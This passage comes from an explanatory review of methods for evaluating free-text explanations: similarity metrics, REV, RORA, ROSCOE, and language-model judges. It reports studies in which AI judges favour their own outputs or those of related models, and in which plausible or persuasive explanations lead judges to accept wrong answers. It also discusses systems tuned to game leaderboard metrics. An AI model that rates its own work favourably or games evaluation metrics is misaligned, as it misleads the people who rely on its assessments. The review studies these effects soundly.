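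The test also used the same pool of explanations as the training data, so it can't show whether the metric would work for other subjects, longer explanations or newer models. *LFQA-E* gives some reason for doubt. It includes reward models, which developers train on people's preferences to give higher scores to answers people like. One of these, Skywork-Reward-Gemma, scored 75.3 and 69.5 percent on two standard tests for such models but only 52.2 percent on *LFQA-E*, slightly below BERTScore. Part of that drop is due to the design of *LFQA-E*, since its pairs were deliberately close and reward models don't learn to declare ties.

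Some models trained specifically to evaluate text did well in English but not in Chinese. Auto-J, a bilingual one, agreed with the experts on 66.8 percent of the English comparisons, the best result of any method at the researchers' standard settings, but on only 51.9 percent of the Chinese ones. That is a drop of about 15 points, compared with about 6 for ROUGE. The Chinese questions came from examinations instead of Reddit, so language may not be the only cause.

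A trained metric is most likely to work on new explanations when they resemble its training data in subject, length and typical faults, and when the quality it measures is visible in the text. For example, a metric trained to detect contradictions in short fact-checks might also work on short fact-checks from another website. A metric for overall quality is less likely to carry over, and it would be unwise to use either metric on page-long explanations of physics.

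The only way to know whether a metric still follows human judgement on new explanations is to collect human ratings for a sample of them and measure the correlation again. With 100 explanations, if the measured correlation is 0.4, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55. That is precise enough to detect a metric that no longer works at all, but choosing between two similar metrics would take several times as many explanations.

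## Which differences do automatic scores miss, and what follows from that?

Weak correlations show that similarity scores often differ from human judgments, but not what they differ on. Some researchers have examined these differences and found them large enough to change which system ranks higher.

### Valid explanations that differ from the reference

Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, noticed that their models' explanations looked good when they read them but scored badly. One exam question was about what will most likely happen when people clear trees from the land, and the answer was soil erosion. The reference explanation included the fact that plant roots inhibit erosion. A model's explanation included the facts that tree roots decrease erosion and that more deforestation means more erosion. The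 reasoning is much the same, but the two explanations have no fact in common, so the automatic evaluation counted the model's as neither relevant nor complete.

The questions came from WorldTree V2, a set of about 4,400 school science questions. Each question has one reference explanation, which combines an average of six facts from a store of about 9,000. The explanations are lists of simple facts rather than free text, which makes the problem easier to measure because researchers can count the facts.

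Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million ratings, so two language models each picked the 20 most promising facts per question, and the researchers added any missing reference facts. Three science teachers, each with 8 to 20 years of experience, spent several months rating the resulting 126,000 facts. Two of them rated each fact from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core).

The teachers considered 98.5 percent of the reference facts relevant. They also found 80,600 relevant facts missing from the references, or about 18 per question. That number is probably too high, because the researchers averaged the two teachers' ratings and rounded up, so a fact could count as relevant even if one teacher had called it irrelevant. The teachers' agreement coefficient was 0.46. But more than half of the additional facts, 43,600, had a final rating of important or core.

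Using these ratings changed the order of three models that ranked facts by relevance. With the original references, RoBERTa scored 0.57, BERT 0.54 and TFR-BERT 0.49. When every fact the teachers considered important counted as correct, TFR-BERT moved from last to first with 0.63, ahead of RoBERTa (0.61) and BERT (0.58). TFR-BERT had an advantage because its training data included the teachers' ratings, but under the original scoring it lost points for finding relevant facts that the references left out.

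The researchers then judged whole explanations of 50 questions by hand. An explanation was complete in the automatic evaluation if it contained every reference fact that the teachers had rated important or core, and in the manual evaluation if it led from the question to the answer without significant gaps. One of the researchers judged completeness first, and a teacher agreed with 89 percent of those judgements.

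| Model | Relevant facts, automatic | Relevant facts, manual | Complete explanations, automatic | Complete explanations, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (generates facts) | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| TFR-BERT (ranks facts) | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Schema (fills in patterns) | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

The automatic evaluation underestimated completeness by 23 to 36 percentage points. Even though it already used the teachers' ratings, it also underestimated relevance by up to 29 points, because the models had selected some relevant facts that weren't on the shortlist.

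The models lost different numbers of points, which made the automatic comparison between them unsound. By the automatic scores, the schema model produced twice as many complete explanations as T5, but the manual evaluation found no difference, with both at 44 percent. That is only 22 of 50 explanations each, so the tie is approximate. A researcher relying on the automatic scores would still have had a false reason to abandon T5.

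Writing more references only partly solves this. If 24 facts are relevant to a question, there are 134,596 ways to choose six of them. Most of these combinations wouldn't form a complete explanation, but nobody can check them all to find those that do. Free text makes this harder because each fact can be worded in many ways.

### Sufficient and concise explanations

In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, BLEU and BERTScore tracked human judgments of grammar but not of sufficiency or conciseness. The study's main experiment shows how this can distort a comparison between systems. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite explanations by OPT-13B, a larger language model from 2022, keeping what supported the answer and cutting the padding. They compared its rewrites with explanations from another small model, which they had trained directly on the human explanations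 in ECQA, a commonsense question dataset. Three annotators scored the explanations from 1 to 3.

| System | Sufficiency | Conciseness | BLEU-1 | BERTScore | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 2.02 | 1.73 | 14.3 | 84.4 | 27.5 |
| OPT-13B, rewritten | 2.17 | 2.59 | 13.1 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Small model trained on ECQA | 2.40 | 1.84 | 27.8 | 87.7 | 16.8 |

Rewriting made the explanations much more concise and slightly more sufficient, but BLEU fell and BERTScore rose by only 0.6 points. The model trained on ECQA scored about twice as high on BLEU as the others. People also found its explanations the most sufficient, but much less concise than the rewritten ones. Some of its lead in BLEU probably comes from having learned how ECQA's writers phrase things.

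BLEU did move in the right direction on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, where rewriting raised conciseness from 1.23 to 2.22 and BLEU-1 from 17.0 to 21.0. Without human ratings, the researchers could not have known that BLEU was misleading on only one of the two datasets.

### Usefulness to the reader

A similarity metric compares two texts without accounting for who will read them. Readability formulas help little, since they barely separated the three educational levels in *ELI-WHY*. Schuff and colleagues investigated whether an automatic score at least tracks what readers say is useful.

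The evaluated systems came from the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering task. Each system answers a question and selects sentences from Wikipedia articles to explain its answer, so the results apply only indirectly to free-text explanations. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which combines the answer's overlap with the reference answer and the selected sentences' overlap with the reference sentences.

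The researchers chose ten real systems and invented five more. Three of the invented systems always gave the reference answer, paired with the reference sentences, random sentences, or every sentence from the ten articles supplied with the question. The other two gave a random answer with either the reference sentences or random sentences. Each of the 75 crowdworkers judged one system's responses to 25 questions, with five workers per system. They rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this (utility), and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached its answer (consistency). At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

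Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The researchers also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures which tend to rise and fall together. It produced four groups:

- automatic scores for the answer, together with people's ratings of its correctness
- automatic scores for the selected sentences, together with joint-F1
- people's ratings of utility, consistency and usability, together with three other automatic scores
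- the length of the explanation in words and in sentences

The automatic answer scores therefore measured roughly what people meant by a correct answer. But joint-F1, the score used to rank the competing systems, did not group with any human rating.

This grouping is tentative, because the researchers had 20 measures but only 15 systems. Only four of the 14 methods they used to choose the number of groups gave four groups. Joint precision and joint recall, the two components of joint-F1, were in the same group as the readers' ratings, but joint-F1 itself was not. This is odd and suggests that more data could change the result.

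The made-up system that gave the reference answers and sentences came first on every automatic ranking, but people rated seven of the ten real systems as more usable. They also gave a slightly higher usability score to the system that showed them every sentence from all the articles (0.86 against 0.83). With five raters per system, such small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign that readers valued the reference sentences as highly as the automatic rankings would suggest.

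### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Suppose joint-F1 starts out as a fair guide to how helpful explanations are, and developers keep every change that raises it. Some of these changes also help readers, while others only teach the system which sentences the dataset's annotators tended to select. Once developers have used up the easy improvements, more of the gains may come from changes that only help the system match the references.

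Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect by grouping the systems by submission date into moving 12-month windows and calculating how joint-F1 correlated with the human ratings in each window. Over about three years of submissions, the correlations fell from moderately positive to low and, in some cases, negative. All the ratings came from a single study, so a change in people's tastes can't explain the fall. But there were only ten real systems, so each window contained few. If the later systems also had more similar scores, that alone could have weakened the correlations. The result is consistent with Goodhart's law but doesn't prove that it caused the fall.

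The researchers recommend rechecking automatic scores against human judgments from time to time, and having people evaluate a system after its developers finish tuning it. They also recommend reporting several scores separately instead of averaging them, because a system that games one score may do worse on another.

They suggest using Pareto fronts to rank systems without averaging their scores. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This avoids having to weigh usability against mental effort, but it can leave many systems tied for first. On the human ratings, eight of the 15 systems reached the first front, including the one that paired the reference sentences with random answers.

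### REV: what does the explanation add?

Some newer scores don't need a reference for each explanation. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, proposed one that measures how much an explanation adds to a plain restatement of the question and answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Two language models then try to predict the answer. One learned from restatements alone and sees only the restatement *b*. The other learned from human explanations as well, and also sees the explanation *r*. For an answer *y*,

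REV = log P(*y* given *r* and *b*) − log P(*y* given *b*)

If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.4 to 0.8, REV is ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. If the probability stays at 0.4, REV is 0, and if it falls to 0.2, REV is −0.69. A positive score means the explanation supports the answer with new information, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer.

REV should therefore score the circular spoon explanation, "Metal feels colder than wood does", near 0. The valid explanation should get a higher score for mentioning insulation, even though the reference describes the metal instead. But REV doesn't check facts, so the false claim that metal conducts heat more slowly could also get a positive score. So could an explanation of a wrong answer, if it supports that answer with new information.

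To test REV, Chen and colleagues took 230 ECQA questions, each with one human explanation and three from differently trained models. Crowdworkers judged whether each explanation justified the answer and how much information it added. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the crowdworkers did, while two older scores based on prediction accuracy reversed the bottom two. With only four sources, this is encouraging but not strong evidence. On a separate set of 250 GPT-3 explanations, REV matched human judgments of whether an explanation supported the answer 80 percent of the time.

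A later test, in *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), was much less favourable. It used yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A restatement of such a question already gives away the answer, so a real explanation has almost nothing left to add. The test compared REV with the paper's own score, also called RORA. RORA finds the words in an explanation that give away the answer and makes copies of the explanation in which those words fit the opposite answer. It then trains its model on both versions, so the model learns to ignore the giveaway words.

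| Text | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human explanation plus a sentence giving the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement of question and answer | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Only a sentence giving the answer | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV gave its highest score to a text that only stated the answer, and ranked the human explanation last. RORA scored both versions of the human explanation well above the other two texts.

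Jiang and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge explanations that four models wrote for 229 questions. People ranked GPT-4 first, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. RORA produced the same order, but REV gave its highest score to Flan-T5. For individual explanations, the correlation with people's scores was 0.05 for REV and 0.36 for RORA.

Yes-or-no questions are especially hard for REV. On multiple-choice questions, however, the same researchers found that it scored human explanations far above a bare statement of the answer (0.284 against −0.010). REV is therefore a reasonable way to detect circular explanations when the restatement leaves some doubt about the answer. RORA detects them on both kinds of question, but neither score checks facts or accounts for what a particular reader already knows.

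### ROSCOE: checking the steps

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines 18 scores for step-by-step explanations. One compares each step with the most similar sentence in the problem and averages the results. The researchers call this "faithfulness", but it measures whether the steps match the problem statement, not whether they show how the model reached its answer. Another is lower when a step repeats an earlier one. A third uses a language model to estimate how likely any two steps are to contradict each other, and subtracts the highest probability from 1.

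ROSCOE's scores can be high for a valid explanation that resembles no reference, and they can detect repetition, which makes an explanation less concise. They can also detect a false claim if it contradicts the problem or another step. The false claim "Metal conducts heat more slowly than wood" would go undetected if the rest of the explanation was consistent with it. Detecting a missing step still requires a reference, so ROSCOE only partly solves the problem of sufficiency.

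Golovneva and colleagues first tested the scores on human-written explanations, half of which they had damaged, for example by repeating or removing a step. They used Somers' *D*, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how consistently each score separated damaged explanations from intact ones. The best result on each of the six datasets ranged from 0.79 to 1.00.

The researchers then used explanations by language models, in which five expert annotators had marked the errors. The best results on these five datasets ranged from 0.54 to 0.82. ROUGE-L reached 0.56 at most and was negative on two of the datasets. But they reported the highest value among many combinations of score and error type, so someone choosing a score in advance would probably do worse.

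No single cut-off worked for all the datasets. One of the scores compares the whole explanation with the problem. A cut-off of about 0.95 on this score separated explanations with repeated steps from intact ones in one dataset, but in another it would have flagged almost every explanation, including the intact ones.

Later studies found further weaknesses:

- Li and colleagues found the scores noisy and very sensitive to an explanation's style. They used model judges instead.
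- In *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), three versions of a Qwen model, each with different training, differed on the study's own measures of knowledge and reasoning, but all averaged 0.781 on ROSCOE's comparison with the problem statement.
- *LlamaV-o1* (2025) points out that a small error can ruin a chain of reasoning without lowering such scores much. Its evaluation went back to references, with GPT-4o comparing each model's reasoning with a correct chain.

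*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) is the most direct retest. Three experts judged 600 step-by-step explanations from four datasets. The association between an average of the ROSCOE scores and the experts' judgements (Somers' *D*) ranged from −0.03 to 0.21, and was close to zero or negative on two of the datasets. The researchers' own score, MarODE, did better, at 0.17 to 0.34, but the association was still weak.

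Nandi and colleagues also damaged other explanations in new ways, with up to six faults in each, and the ROSCOE average then reached at most 0.10. They conclude that ROSCOE's scores depend heavily on the kinds of damage used in the original test. That is probably part of the reason for the low result, but the comparison is harsh because the original study reported the highest result across all kinds of damage for each dataset, whereas Nandi and colleagues averaged the scores and mixed the faults. The 600 explanations also came from established datasets, so they may have included few bad ones for any score to detect.

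### What similarity metrics are good for

Similarity metrics still have uses. They cost little to run and are repeatable, so a fall in the score can't be due to annotator fatigue. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, says that automatic metrics let developers build and tune systems without human feedback, but it also reports that studies often find no correlation, or inconsistent correlations, with human judgement.

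Similarity metrics are best at detecting broken output. A bug that cuts explanations off after three words, or repeats one sentence for every question, will lower almost any of them. They can also detect regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* reports that removing the compression step from its rewriting model lowered BLEU-4 from 3.2 to 1.9. The share of distinct word pairs in the output also fell from 48 to 19 percent, and the explanations became longer, so the problem was clear without human annotators.

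A developer can keep a fixed set of a few hundred questions with reference explanations and use an automatic metric to score the system's explanations after every change. If the score falls sharply, the developer should read the explanations whose scores fell most. Some may be valid explanations in new words, and their lower scores don't mean the system got worse. This works best for successive versions of one system, because their style usually stays similar. Two unrelated systems may differ in length and wording, and the one whose explanations more closely resemble the references may score higher for that reason.

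Changing "faster" to "slower" can make an explanation wrong while hardly affecting its score, so a steady score doesn't show that the explanations are still good. Small gains are also poor evidence of improvement, especially after months of tuning against the same metric. Before releasing a new version of the model, the developer should have people compare its explanations with the old ones, without showing them the scores.

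## Can a language model stand in for the human judge?

A similarity metric only compares wording, so it cannot detect that the word "slower" makes an explanation of the metal spoon false. A language model's training data includes plenty of physics, so researchers can ask it whether the explanation is right. This is already routine in industry. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations and similar texts. The five who worked at technology companies said they almost always default to automated judges because they can rarely wait for human annotators.

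### Setting up a model judge

A researcher writes a prompt with the question, the answer, the explanation and instructions for judging it, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's reply. The criteria and scale can be the same as those for human judges. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) tried several prompts in *ACORN*, and most models did best with a word-for-word copy of the guidelines for human annotators.

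A model judge can score one explanation at a time or compare two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested both methods. For single texts, they asked the model for a score from 1 to 7 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. If the model gave 5 a probability of 60 percent and 6 a probability of 40 percent, the result would be 5.4. For pairs, they ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, because model judges often favour a text for its position.

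The prompt can also include a reference explanation, which lets the judge compare two texts for meaning instead of relying on what it learned about the subject in training.

Many researchers also ask the model to write its reasons before giving a score, but there is little evidence that this improves its judgments. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that it made older models such as GPT-4o do worse in 45 percent of cases, while putting four worked examples in the prompt helped nearly all of them. In a test of 18 mostly newer models by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, judges qualified to replace a human annotator in 35 percent of cases when they wrote reasons first and in 37 percent when they didn't. Taking the majority verdict over several prompts raised this to 41 percent. Written reasons still help a researcher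 investigate a surprising score, but the score may not depend on them. When Terentowicz and colleagues added a serious invented error to a judge's own list of errors, the score often stayed the same.

### ACORN: swapping a person for a model

The first large test of model judges on free-text explanations was ACORN. Its models are out of date, but researchers still use its methods.

Brassard and colleagues collected 3,500 explanations of answers to two sets of commonsense questions. Some were weak explanations by crowdworkers, some were careful human ones, and 1,000 came from GPT-3.5. They also had GPT-3.5 polish the language of 500 weak ones, so that a judge couldn't identify the good explanations by their writing alone.

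Five annotators judged each explanation on eight criteria, for a total of 140,000 ratings. They identified which answer the explanation supported, rated the explanation overall from one to five stars, and chose whether it added no, some, sufficient or ample new information. The other five criteria, mostly yes-or-no questions, covered whether the explanation was well written, relevant and factual, whether it included anything unnecessary, and whether it showed the difference between the possible answers.

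The researchers then replaced one of the five annotators, chosen at random, with a model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. With GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, agreement stayed the same or rose on most criteria. With the smaller Gemma 2, it fell on all but three. Replacing one annotator changes only four of the ten annotator pairs, so a model can judge noticeably differently from the people without changing alpha much.

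A stricter test compared the models directly with the majority vote of all five people. The best model on each criterion had a rank correlation with the majority of 0.93 for showing the difference between answers, 0.84 for which answer the explanation supported, and only 0.54 for unnecessary information. Correlations for the other criteria were between 0.62 and 0.76.

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether adding a model helps when there are too few human annotators. The majority vote of two annotators correlated at about 0.81 with that of all five. Adding a model raised the correlation to 0.83, while adding a third person raised it to 0.89. Adding a model to three people lowered the correlation slightly.

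That comparison favours the extra person, though, because the third annotator was one of the five whose votes made up the target. This guaranteed part of the improvement, while the model had no vote in the target. A sixth person would have been a fairer comparison, and would probably have helped less. It is still reasonable, as the researchers advise, to use models heavily during development and for filtering, and to keep people for the final evaluation.

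### What model judges are good at

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used newer judges on very different kinds of explanation, and each measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa.

| What the explanation was about | What the judge had to decide | Reference? | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Does it contain the key points of the reference? | Yes | 0.81–0.84 | – |
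| One component of a circuit | Does it describe the component's role correctly? | Yes | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| A whole circuit | Does it describe the task correctly? | Yes | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Contradictions | Does it make two statements compatible? | No | 0.37–0.39 | 0.43 |

In the forecasting study, *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025), models received a series of numbers and background information, and had to explain how the background should affect the forecast. For example, if a series dropped to zero during maintenance, the model would need to explain that estimates of the usual level should exclude those periods. The researchers wrote a reference for each task, and five people checked it. A panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet then looked for the reference's key points in each model's explanation.

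*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two models scored explanations of circuit components. A circuit is a group of components inside a neural network that together carry out a task, such as counting how often a letter has appeared. The researchers used circuits derived from known programs, so they knew what every component did. They used the lower of the two scores for each explanation, because crediting a false claim seemed worse than undervaluing an incomplete one. People checked four explanations for each of only 17 components, which came from ten tasks.

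In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) gave models two statements that seem to conflict, such as "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", and asked for an explanation that reconciles them. A successful one might be that she has to buy it for her colleagues. They gave the judge the familiar task of deciding whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, rather than a new rubric. An explanation succeeds if it doesn't contradict the first statement and, combined with it, implies the second. Repeating that Cassie buys coffee every day would satisfy the second condition but should fail the first.

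The model judges agreed with people most closely when they had a reference, because they only had to check whether a text made certain points, not decide what makes a good explanation. The ACORN results fit this pattern. A judge can identify which answer an explanation supports by comparing it with the answers provided, but judging whether a sentence is unnecessary requires guessing how much the reader needs.

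A model with a low kappa can still be nearly as good a judge as a person, however. The model that judged contradictions agreed with each person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other, so a second person would have been little better. The models that judged whole circuits had a much higher kappa but fell further short of the agreement between people.

Somebody also has to write and check the references, which is practical for a fixed set of tasks but not for every question a user might ask. A judge that checks for the reference's key points can reject a valid explanation that gives other reasons, which is the problem Jansen and colleagues found with science questions.

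### When 86 percent agreement is barely better than chance

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had three inexpensive models and 12 people with a software background judge the same 24 explanations of why a program had failed a test. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the models can reliably replace people in judging the cause, the clarity of the causal chain and the suggested action, but not brevity. The agreement figures no longer seem to support this conclusion when compared with the agreement expected by chance, which can be calculated from the published pass rates.

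| Criterion | People passed | Judges passed | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the right problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 85% |
| Clear causal chain | 78% | 93% | 74% | 74% |
| Says what to do next | 90% | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| Brief | 58% | 90% | 58% | 57% |

Agreement was no better than chance on the causal chain and barely better on the other three criteria. Kappa for the individual judges ranged from about −0.02 to 0.16. Agreement looks weaker on brevity mostly because people passed fewer explanations on that criterion, which left less room for chance agreement. One judge, Grok-4.1-fast, passed every explanation for suggesting an action, which gave it the best agreement of the three.

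According to the published voting figures, each explanation got a pass from at least half of the 12 people on each of the first three criteria. No explanation was considered bad by most people on those criteria, so we can't tell whether the judges would have caught one that was. All 24 explanations came from the same model, working with the same full set of information. A better sample would have included some explanations with known faults.

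The judges' scores did carry some information, though. In another part of the study, models tried to repair the programs with an explanation in the prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.2, in the largest set of trials, 89 percent of repairs passed the test when the explanation's total score was in the top quarter, compared with about a third in the bottom quarter. Part of that gap may come from the code and test results supplied, since the model got the same ones for the repair as for the explanation.

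### The alternative annotator test

None of these coefficients answers the practical question of whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes or no. It needs at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each text, check whether the model or the left-out annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
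3. Calculate the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε. If it is, the model beats that annotator.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

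The margin accounts for a model being cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose a model is closer than the left-out annotator on 10 of 100 explanations, the annotator is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. The model's share is 0.85 and the annotator's is 0.90, so the annotator leads by 0.05. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.5, which gives a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The test statistic is

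*t* = (0.05 − ε) / 0.05

With the margin for crowdworkers, *t* is −1, which is not significant, so the model doesn't beat this annotator, but with the margin for experts, *t* is −3 and it does. The same verdicts can therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker. This makes sense on cost grounds because experts are expensive, but passing the test doesn't prove that the model judges as well as an expert.

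In tests of six older models, at least one passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. Success depended on the criterion being judged. When judging pictures of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When judging emotional support for young people, all of them passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria. Running the test separately for each criterion is therefore safer.

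The original test requires the same people to judge all the texts, which crowdworkers rarely do. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement in November 2026. Their version resembles the swap in ACORN with a significance test added. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by a tenth, so an alpha of 0.60 among people may fall to 0.56. The model passes if the fall stays within that limit in about 95 percent or more of the samples.

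When judges wrote their reasons before the verdict, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Letting each model use its best prompt raised this to 95 (47 percent), but picking the best of up to five attempts will turn some failures into passes by luck. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The datasets cover tasks such as spotting irony or abuse and rating summaries, but none is a collection of explanations. The persuasiveness dataset probably comes closest to testing plausibility, and no judge passed on it. Agreement among people (alpha) was 0.31 on that dataset, and swapping in even the best model lowered it to 0.18.

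Passing the test means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once people's alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Neither version of the test can detect an error that the annotators and the model share. If all three people accept a false explanation of the spoons, a model that also accepts it will look like an excellent replacement for them.

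### Explanations that mislead the judge

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how easily a plausible explanation misleads models. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. In the main part, 14 judges that can process images decided whether the same 180 answers were right, with or without a supporting explanation.

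The judges rejected an average of 42 percent of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 30 percent when the answers came with an ordinary justification. Step-by-step reasoning had about the same effect, and so did arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted between 36 and 39 percent of such answers once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10 percent when the addition was empty filler.

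The judges also rejected fewer of the right answers (13 percent instead of 23). So the explanations made them more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, but no worse at telling the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which could easily hide the problem. The effect on a benchmark score is much larger. Only 47 percent of the 180 answers were right, but the published averages imply that the judges accepted about 67 percent without explanations and 78 percent with ordinary justifications.

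Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. The smaller open models had the largest drops. Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judges to be careful and having them solve the question first, but neither method worked reliably. The questions were hard for these judges, who answered only about half of them correctly on their own. A judge that knows the answer should be harder to mislead, although persuasive arguments also caused errors on a set of easy questions.

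Style can mislead a judge as well. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers to general questions and rewrote the one that a judge had rated lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35 percent of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9 percent when it scored them separately. The judges were four older open models, and the rewriting may have improved some answers.

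People are often more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them, so this finding is a reason to test a human evaluation design before using it with a model. But scores may also have flipped less often because they were less sensitive. In another experiment, the judges scored pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, and they correctly gave both answers the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time. A judge that gives almost everything the same score would also pass this check, but it would be useless for choosing between two decent explanations.

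### Favouritism and consistency

A model may overrate its own explanations, but a high score for itself doesn't prove this, since its explanations may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the two. Leaving out some adjustments, their model is

judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a model from the same family did)

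Here β measures how closely the judge follows people's ratings, γ its bias towards its own texts and λ its bias towards texts from related models. With a constant of 0, a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25, a judge would give its own text 0.65 and an unrelated model's text 0.40, even though people rated both at 0.5. Across 5,364 answers and summaries, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own texts and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own texts. All nine judges are from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias may have changed since, but the method works for any judge.

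It also shows what is missing from the study of program failures, in which GPT-5-mini wrote all 24 explanations. GPT-5-mini passed fewer of them than the other two judges did on every criterion. It may be harsher on its own explanations, or it may simply be a stricter judge. Finding out would require having it judge explanations by other models too. Until someone tests this, it is sensible to use a judge from a different model family than the systems being compared.

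A model judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97 percent of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92 percent. Yet their scores correlated with people's average scores at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were too high by 23 and 10 points, respectively. The nine people's scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the models' poor results. Stronger judges would surely do better, but repeating the same prompt can't show that they do, because it measures only random variation and would not reveal a bias that recurs every time, such as one towards confident prose.

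### Showing each judge only what it needs

If an explanation can sway a judge's verdict on an answer, one remedy is to hide the explanation from the judge. In JUPE, this would have caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, apply the same idea to explanations themselves. They studied systems that describe in words what a language model's internal state represents while it processes a text. Three separate judges assess each description:

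- One sees the description and a question, such as what the original text was about, and has to answer from the description alone. This measures how much useful information it contains.
- Another sees the description and the original text, splits the description into single claims, and checks whether the text supports each of them. It has to quote its evidence when it finds support or a contradiction.
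- The last sees only the description, and marks unclear wording, contradictions within it and padding.

If one prompt covered everything, a high rating on one quality could raise the ratings on the others, as it does with people. With separate prompts, the judge of usefulness can't use the original text to fill gaps in a vague description, because it isn't given that text, and the judge of writing can't mark down a clear sentence for being false.

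The separate results differed widely. For four systems released by Anthropic, the first judge answered 79 to 86 percent of the classification questions correctly, yet the original text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. One description of a text about the singer Jonn Hart gave him three different real names, all wrong. Proving that each judge is accurate still requires a comparison with people.

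In the spoon example, one judge could read only the explanation and predict whether a metal bench will feel colder than a wooden one. Another could check each claim against a physics textbook, and would have a good chance of catching the mistaken word "slower". A third could look for repetition without knowing whether the physics is right.

Separate scores can also mislead. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a model wrongly describes the relationship between a cow and some sheep as symbiotic, but its explanation gets full marks for covering the relevant concepts because it mentions both animals. The researchers built a tool that plots several automatic scores and shows the evidence behind each one. In ten minutes, 16 people with machine-learning experience found an average of 2.4 possible problems using the tool, compared with 1.7 using a spreadsheet. Nobody checked whether these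 were real problems, but looking at cases where scores disagree is a better use of time than opening explanations at random.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

One professor whom Hossain and colleagues interviewed usually has people label a small part of the data and compares their labels with the automatic scores. Researchers can also use these labels to correct the judge's average score.

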